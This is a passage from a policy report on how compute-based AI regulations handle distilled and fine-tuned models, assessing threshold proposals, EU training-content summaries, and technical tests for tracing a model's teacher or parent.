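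The Llama version closely resembles Modified Open Model. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens, and one pass through them took about 0.03% of the compute used to train a 70-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens. A regulator looking at either the fine-tuning compute or the total compute would have seen no sign of the improvement.

It is less clear how much of this ability came from R1. The base models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the worked solutions may have taught them to use it. If so, the compute used to train the base models matters more than the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers used synthetic data to raise a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, with about 2% of the model's original training compute.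 They add that small models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

Small models also improve for reasons unrelated to distillation, such as better algorithms and cleaner data. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* observes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks 18 months after its release. A high score alone does not show that a small model learned from a large one.

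These comparisons are old for this field. Public tests of small distilled models against the frontier models of 2026 are hard to find, particularly for dangerous capabilities. The 2026 studies above mostly compare students with one another, so they are useful to a developer choosing a teacher but not to a regulator who needs to know how close a model like Student comes to a model like Teacher.

### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

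*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards a model's total compute only if it takes more than 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several. This is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining. Adding up the rounds improves on the EU's one-third rule, which leaves open what happens when several companies modify a model in turn.

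They derived the figure from the Chinchilla experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which measured how loss falls as compute rises. Loss in those experiments varied by about 1% by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a fall of 2%, which would be statistically significant. They assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

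or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up.

The calculation applies the exponent to the wrong quantity, though its arithmetic is correct. In the Chinchilla formula, part of the loss is fixed because no amount of training can make text fully predictable, and the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the rest. For the Chinchilla model, the formula gives a fixed loss of 1.69 and a removable loss of about 0.25. A 2% fall in the total is therefore a 16% fall in the removable part, which takes about three times the compute instead of 14.4% more. The base of Modified Open Model would need even more compute because its developer has already trained it on so much data. By the same formula, 15% more tokens would lower its loss by about 0.2%, and lowering it by 2% would take eight times as many tokens.

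The 15% threshold is therefore much too low by its own standard, loss on general text, but much too high for particular skills, as the R1 models show. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Both errors in the threshold arise because loss on general text is a poor measure of what fine-tuning changes.

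Modified Open Model's fine-tuning would have to be more than 500 times larger to count. The proposal does not affect Student, which started from random weights.

### Covering students or lowering the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos offer legislators two options for distillation and other reuse of models. A law could cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. This would include students of an "incognito" teacher, which its developer trains but never releases. Or a law could lower the threshold for models made through reuse, in proportion to the compute that reuse saves. They put the saving at up to about tenfold, so the threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

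The tenfold figure is a rough summary of very different results. Orca, a small model trained on the output of ChatGPT and GPT-4, used a tenth as much compute as ChatGPT. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and MiniMA used a fiftieth as much compute as its teacher. Two other techniques, which use trained agents to speed up another agent's reinforcement learning, reached a given level of performance with roughly a tenth of the training.

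Most of the distillation figures compare a student with its teacher. A student that takes a tenth of the compute is a tenfold saving only if it performs as well as its teacher, and students often don't. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by policy writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Those figures don't show how much compute a model trained without distillation would have needed to reach the same 97%.

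In the chart where Pistillo and Villalobos make the right comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. But Busbridge and colleagues found that this advantage disappears once the student has enough data. Pistillo and Villalobos call for better estimates because the experiments they used were not designed to measure compute savings.

Whether the EU would cover Student depends on how far the threshold is lowered. Student's own training took 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 threshold that a tenfold reduction would set. The EU also counts the compute that Teacher used to write private text, which brings the total to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above 10^24 but below 4 × 10^24, the threshold if it were lowered by 2.5 times. In the United States, the tenfold reduction would matter only if Student learned from soft labels and Teacher's forward passes counted.

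The results for Modified Open Model are odder. Its base is an ordinary model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's usual threshold. Fine-tuning it on Teacher's text would make it a reused model with a threshold of 10^24, so 4 billion tokens would bring it under the law. A few thousand tokens might do the same, because the proposal sets no minimum. Covering Modified Open Model may well be sensible, since R1's text improved Llama, but the rule would also cover a useless fine-tune.

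Pistillo and Villalobos expected either option to be manageable because, by the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained models above 10^24 FLOP. But under the first option, the workload would depend on the number of students, which could be far larger. They concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow quickly, and note that a team of six made Orca.

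### Counting what the developer spent

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, start from the developer's whole project instead of the final model. Four of their seven principles bear on distillation and reuse:

- A developer counts everything it spends on developing the model, including the training of a teacher.
- It leaves out open models and data that it gets free from others. Regulators might still count anything the same developer published in the previous six months, so that nobody can release a half-finished model and then continue training it at no cost.
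- Where it cannot know a figure, such as the compute behind a closed model's answers, it makes a reasonable estimate and explains it in an itemised report.
- Cost and compute have separate thresholds, and exceeding either is enough.

If Teacher's developer makes Student, Student's total under the first principle is above 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds every threshold. An outside company that buys a trillion tokens has to count the purchase, which brings its total to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues do not say clearly whether it must also count a share of Teacher's training. The separate cost threshold would help, because a buyer knows the price of the text even if it knows nothing about Teacher. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the text would cost $5 million, about eight times the cost of the computing for Student's own training.

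Modified Open Model's total would be only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, because its base was openly available and only the fine-tuning and Teacher's text count. Casper and colleagues justify the exemption partly by arguing that anyone can already use such models, much as the 2025 export rule did. But the exemption applies even when the base is above the threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might want a special rule for that case, but they leave the question open.

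Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek's V3 to show how a narrow count misleads. V3's published training cost, which US agencies also called misleading, left out the training of R1, from which V3 learned. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base weights, so if each model's total included the other's, the sum would never end. A workable rule has to count each training run once, as the 2025 export rule did.

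### Testing the model or regulating the company

Other proposals rely less on compute or don't use it at all. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks in question. Student and Modified Open Model would then be covered if they performed well enough, and nobody would have to trace their origins. But someone would have to test every plausible model, including those from companies unknown to regulators.

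Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler also favour, in which compute determines which models are tested for capabilities. This system works well for avoiding burdens on large but harmless models, but it misses small, dangerous ones. Student would fall below the compute threshold, so nobody would test it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, proposes that regulators also monitor other inputs, including data. If a developer had to disclose large purchases of synthetic text, it would find it hard to hide that Student had a teacher.

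In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of individual models. The law would cover a company if, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computing exceeded a set amount. They point to OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and programming within months of o1's release and probably took less than 10^26 operations to train. Under their approach, o3-mini's training compute would not matter because OpenAI itself would be covered.

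California's law already singles out large developers but ties most of their duties to frontier models. A rule like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could cover everything a large developer makes, including a Student made by Teacher's developer. It would not cover the same model if a small firm had made it from purchased text. That may be acceptable if only large companies can reach frontier capabilities, but distillation weakens that assumption.

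| Proposal | Student | Modified Open Model |
|---|---|---|
| Count fine-tuning above 15% (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Not affected | Fine-tuning too small to count |
| Cover every student of a covered teacher (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Covered | Covered, if fine-tuning on Teacher's text is distillation |
| Lower thresholds tenfold (Pistillo and Villalobos) | EU: covered if Teacher's private text counts. US: covered only if soft labels count | EU: covered. US: not covered |
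| Count the whole project (Casper and colleagues) | Covered if Teacher's developer made it; otherwise probably not | Not covered |
| Test capabilities (Center for Data Innovation) | Depends on its results | Depends on its results |
| Regulate large developers (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Covered if a large developer made it | Covered if a large developer fine-tuned it |

### Should a teacher's compute count?

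The best argument for counting the teacher's compute is that the student inherits some of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did far better when trained on text from R1 than with reinforcement learning alone, and a rule that ignores R1 leaves out the source of that improvement. Synthetic data can also account for much of a project's compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though that is an extreme case. Counting the teacher's compute would also stop a company from training a huge model in private and selling only its students. The EU permits this because it excludes the parent's training from the count.

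A full count, however, treats every student as if it were as capable as its teacher. Suppose a company trains a simple chatbot with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of Teacher's text. Training the chatbot takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, but its legal total would be forty million times higher and exceed every threshold. The company would have to assess the chatbot for catastrophic risks it could not pose.

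Counting the same operations in every student's total would be a serious flaw if compute measured effort or cost. It matters less when compute is a proxy for ability, because training a second student doesn't make the first less capable. If a hundred students are dangerous, a law should cover all of them. Double counting is a bigger problem for Casper and colleagues, whose method is meant to measure what a project cost.

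An outside company would also have to estimate a closed teacher's training compute, as under the 2025 export rule. Two companies estimating honestly could get totals for the same model that fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The hardest problem is deciding where to stop counting. Ordinary web text now contains a lot of AI output. If only 1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset came from earlier models, it would include 150 billion AI-generated tokens, nearly forty times as many as the company behind Modified Open Model deliberately took from Teacher. A rule with no minimum would add the training compute of all those earlier models to almost every new one. Nearly every model would then be above the threshold, so the threshold would no longer separate capable models from the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether, if a covered model discovers a more efficient architecture, every model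 that uses it should count as covered too.

A legislator could set a minimum for counting the teacher's training compute, as the 2025 export rule did at 10% of training operations, or count that compute in proportion to the teacher's share of the student's data. A proportional count would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to Student's total, which is 6.7% of Teacher's training compute and enough to exceed the EU threshold. It would add about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to Modified Open Model's total, which would stay below the threshold. But the R1 models gained a great deal from a tiny share of their data, so neither method would identify the models that learned most from their teachers.

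The evidence therefore supports testing a student because it had a teacher, rather than adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. Hacker and Holweg's presumption for students of covered models is close to this. A developer that deliberately trained on a covered teacher's output would run a few inexpensive capability tests, and the full duties would apply only if the student scored high. The chatbot would be exempt within a day, while Student and Modified Open Model would be judged on what they can do. Such a rule doesn't require a figure for Teacher's compute, but regulators would need to know that Teacher was involved, which a developer may prefer to hide.

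## How a regulator can find out what a model was made from

A regulator can ask a developer what its model came from, or examine the model for signs of a parent. Examination works well for copies and fine-tuned versions, which still contain their parents' weights, but much less well for a model like Student, whose developer started from random weights. For distilled models, the law therefore depends mainly on what developers disclose.

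### What providers must disclose in the EU

The AI Office can request a general-purpose model's technical documentation, one of two documents its provider prepares that may show what the model was made from. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the documentation's contents, including the provenance of the training data and the compute used. The list does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so providers have to decide whether "provenance" covers the model that generated synthetic training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from preparing this documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

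The other document is a public summary of the training content, which open-source providers must publish too. Providers fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", with distillation as the main example. If the other model is on the market, the provider must "specify the name" and link to that model's own summary. Another field covers models that are not on the market, including the provider's own. A company that trained a large private teacher only to distil it would therefore have to mention the teacher, even though the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total. Under "Model dependencies", the provider of a modified model identifies the model it was based on.

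Student's summary should therefore name Teacher. The company behind Modified Open Model is not a provider, so it publishes no summary.

Providers report only the total amount of text from all sources, as one of three bands, so the form does not show how much a teacher wrote. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A reader of Student's summary could not tell whether Teacher wrote 1 trillion tokens or 14 trillion, and so could not estimate Student's cumulative compute. Providers can also leave out models used only to clean or enrich data. If Student's developer bought a ready-made private dataset instead of ordering one, it could probably describe the contents in general terms without naming Teacher.

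### What the summaries show so far

Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that there were no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. A month later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored each against up to 242 criteria. For transparency about synthetic and other data, Phi-4's document scored 9%. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60%, because the company had left out the field for models on the market and put the information in the next field. The other three scored 100%, but the scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether the answers are true.

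Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, which includes two of the same researchers, tracks them on a website called *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December the site listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models whose summaries the lab believed to be mandatory but could not find. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek's for V4 got a D+ for both. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may use" a method, and found similar problems in the answers on synthetic data. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that collects the summaries, points out that there is no single register of them.

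Even an honest developer may not know every model that contributed to its own. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reads papers, dataset pages and code, then traces each model it finds back to that model's own sources. For four unusually well-documented releases, the system found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI system confirmed, in chains of up to eight steps. The main paper on one model, DR Tulu, attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models, but some of the data came from a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude by default. In several cases, the developers had not known about a dependency.

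In a wider count of 1,654 links, only 28 involved inherited weights, while 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing data. Some of these links would not appear in the EU form. For example, a classifier trained on Llama's ratings helped select SmolLM3's mathematics data, and this probably counts as cleaning. Adhikesaven and colleagues found only links that developers had declared somewhere, so the true numbers are higher.

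### Comparing weights

A tester who has both models' weights lines up the matching blocks and calculates the correlation between them:

r = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights in the same position in the two models. If the developers started from different random numbers, r should be close to zero. For a block of n weights, chance produces values of around 1/√n. A block of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights, so a chance correlation would be about 0.0001. Light fine-tuning leaves r close to 1, and rounding to four bits typically leaves it at about 0.99.

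A merged model takes one more step. If b is the common base and p₁ and p₂ are the suspected parents, the tester looks for the proportions α and β that best reproduce the merged model m:

m − b ≈ α(p₁ − b) + β(p₂ − b).

If almost nothing is left over, the tester has found both parents and how much each contributed. In a pruned model, the remaining weights still match the parent's, but the tester has to work out which parts the developer removed.

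A high correlation between two models' weights shows that they are related, but not which came first. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model also resemble each other, though neither was made from the other, so the tester also needs release dates or records. Closed models are harder to test because their weights are private, but the Commission can demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, and the developer of a stolen model would have a strong reason to cooperate.

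### Comparing answers

A regulator who can only send prompts to a model can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose short random prompts for which the next token is hard to guess.
2. Record the token that each model considers most likely. The models are the suspected descendant, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated "control" models.
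3. Calculate how often the descendant agrees with the parent and with each control.
4. Infer descent only if agreement with the parent is higher than with every control, by more than chance would explain.

Researchers tested over 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts each, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. When the tester already suspected a particular parent, nearly all positive results were correct. But in the larger of the two collections tested, 383 of the 531 models were descendants. If a regulator screened a population with a smaller share of descendants, more of its accusations would be wrong.

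The test can also mistake shared training data for descent. For example, two medical models trained separately on similar texts may often agree. Nikolić and colleagues found that using more prompts made positive results slightly less reliable, because the test started to detect weaker similarities with other causes. The controls matter even more. With only four, chosen at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of positive results were correct.

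### Identifying a student's teacher

A student does not inherit its teacher's weights. It inherits tendencies in wording and reasoning, which other models may share. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for these tendencies by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models.) Their method has four steps:

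1. Have each candidate teacher answer the same public prompts.
2. Calculate the student's average loss on each candidate's answers, which measures how badly it predicts them.
3. Do the same for the earlier version, called the reference.
4. Subtract the student's loss from the reference's. The candidate with the largest difference is the likeliest teacher.

The reference is essential because some text is easy for any model to predict. The researchers made 19 students using three teachers. When they used only the student's predictions, they identified the teacher of 2 students. With a reference, they identified the teacher of all 19, choosing from four candidates each time. They also correctly picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for each of seven public models known to have learned from it. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

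It is harder to tell whether the true teacher is among the candidates. To test for this, the researchers required the top candidate to beat the second by a set margin on two sets of prompts. They set the margin using other student models, then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would name a wrong one.

| Students tested | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher named after removal |
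|---|---|---|
| 19 made by the researchers; margin set using the same teachers | 13 | 0 |
| The same 19; margin set using other teachers | 13 | 5 |
| 7 public students of R1; margin set using other R1 students | 6 | 0 |

Even with no errors in 19 trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. Every model in the table had a teacher, so these trials do not show how often the test would wrongly flag a model that was not distilled.

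The method requires token probabilities from the student and the reference, so it suits models whose weights are open or whose developers cooperate. It also works best with the teacher's full reasoning. With only R1's final answers, it identified none of the seven public students correctly. If the teacher is closed, a regulator might need its developer to supply that reasoning.

Modified Open Model suits the test well because its base is public and can serve as the reference. Student has no earlier version to use as a reference except random numbers. Rawat and colleagues had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-OSS and used the much older GPT-2 XL as the reference. R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, but the researchers call the result highly uncertain, partly because both models may have learned from OpenAI's o1. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025)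 presents a method that needs the student's weights and a list of candidate teachers but no earlier version, though Rawat and colleagues describe it as work on image models.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and names

The teacher's developer could make detection easier by watermarking the teacher's text. In one common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary in half, then makes tokens in one half slightly more likely. A student trained on enough of this text may learn the same preference. To check, the tester needs the key and a sample of the student's writing. Without a watermark, about half the tokens should come from the favoured half. If 5,200 out of 10,000 do, the count is four standard deviations above the expected 5,000. A count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

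That figure rules out chance, but not innocent exposure to Teacher's text on the web. A watermark also cannot reveal training on text that Teacher wrote before its developer introduced one. Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that training can often weaken or remove the signal.

Some models' answers contain an unintended fingerprint that can carry over to models trained on them. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters more often than other models, and Rawat and colleagues found traces of this pattern in all four students they trained on o1's answers. But three of Google's Gemma models, which the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, showed a smaller but statistically significant effect. The researchers treat the fingerprint as a clue that needs other evidence.

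A model's own statement that another company made it is even weaker evidence. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot names its developer, and a model trained on them may repeat the most common name. The statement looks the same whether the model learned the name from a few web pages or from millions of purchased answers. A correct name also proves little, since developers routinely train their models to give it.

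### Would the tests support a fine?

The laws in the earlier chapters do not set a numerical standard of proof. To fine a provider under the AI Act, the Commission must show that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can review the fine in full. EU courts give the company the benefit of the doubt in competition cases, which are a reasonable guide here. In an ordinary civil case in California, the Attorney General must show that a violation is more likely than not. The standard for the US Entity List is lower. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests.

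| What the regulator wants to prove | Best technical evidence | Enough for an EU fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised Copy came from Teacher | Matching weights | Yes, on the question of origin |
| Modified Open Model came from its base | Matching weights | Yes, on the question of origin |
| Modified Open Model learned from Teacher | Teacher identification, with the base as reference | Not by itself |
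| Student learned from Teacher | A watermark, if Teacher's developer used one | Only with evidence that the text did not come from the web |

Teacher identification is not enough, because most accusations could be wrong if few of the suspected students learned from a listed teacher. Suppose a regulator tests 190 suspects, of which 19 learned from a teacher on its list and 171 from some other model. At the rates in the table's second row for the researchers' own students, the test would identify the right teacher for 13 students and a wrong one for 45, so 22% of the accusations would be right. If half the suspects had learned from a listed teacher, the figure would be 72%, which might satisfy a civil court but would leave plenty of doubt for a company to use in its defense.

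The tests are more useful as grounds for demanding records. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for refusing to supply information or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Paul Weiss notes that providers outside the Code of Practice may face more requests for information. The teacher's developer may have logs showing that a customer collected a trillion tokens, but the student's training files can show what the customer did with them. A regulator with the logs, the files and a positive test would have a strong case, and probably wouldn't need the test.

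### Checking the compute figure

Regulators also have few ways to check the compute that a developer reports. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, the UK and the revoked US executive order, and found no independent technical mechanism in any of them for verifying reported figures.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most practical source. They show the type of chip and the hours used, but not how hard the chips worked. Student's 506,000 hours on H100 chips therefore establish only an upper limit of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 9 × 10^23 if the chips ran at half their peak speed, and 5.4 × 10^23 at 30%. Billing records also leave out computers that a developer owns, and no cloud company can see what a customer runs elsewhere. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but by itself it does not distinguish AI training from climate modelling.

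Chips that securely count their own operations would give better figures. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to put enough of them into use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they offer little protection against tampering.

Distilled models are harder to check because much of the relevant computation happens outside the student's training run. If Teacher's developer trains Student on soft labels, most of the compute goes into Teacher's forward passes, which may look much like Teacher's ordinary work for customers. Ansari reports that software can detect AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy when the cloud customer is not trying to hide it. Such software would probably detect Student's training run but miss the forward passes,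 whose compute makes Student a systemic-risk model.
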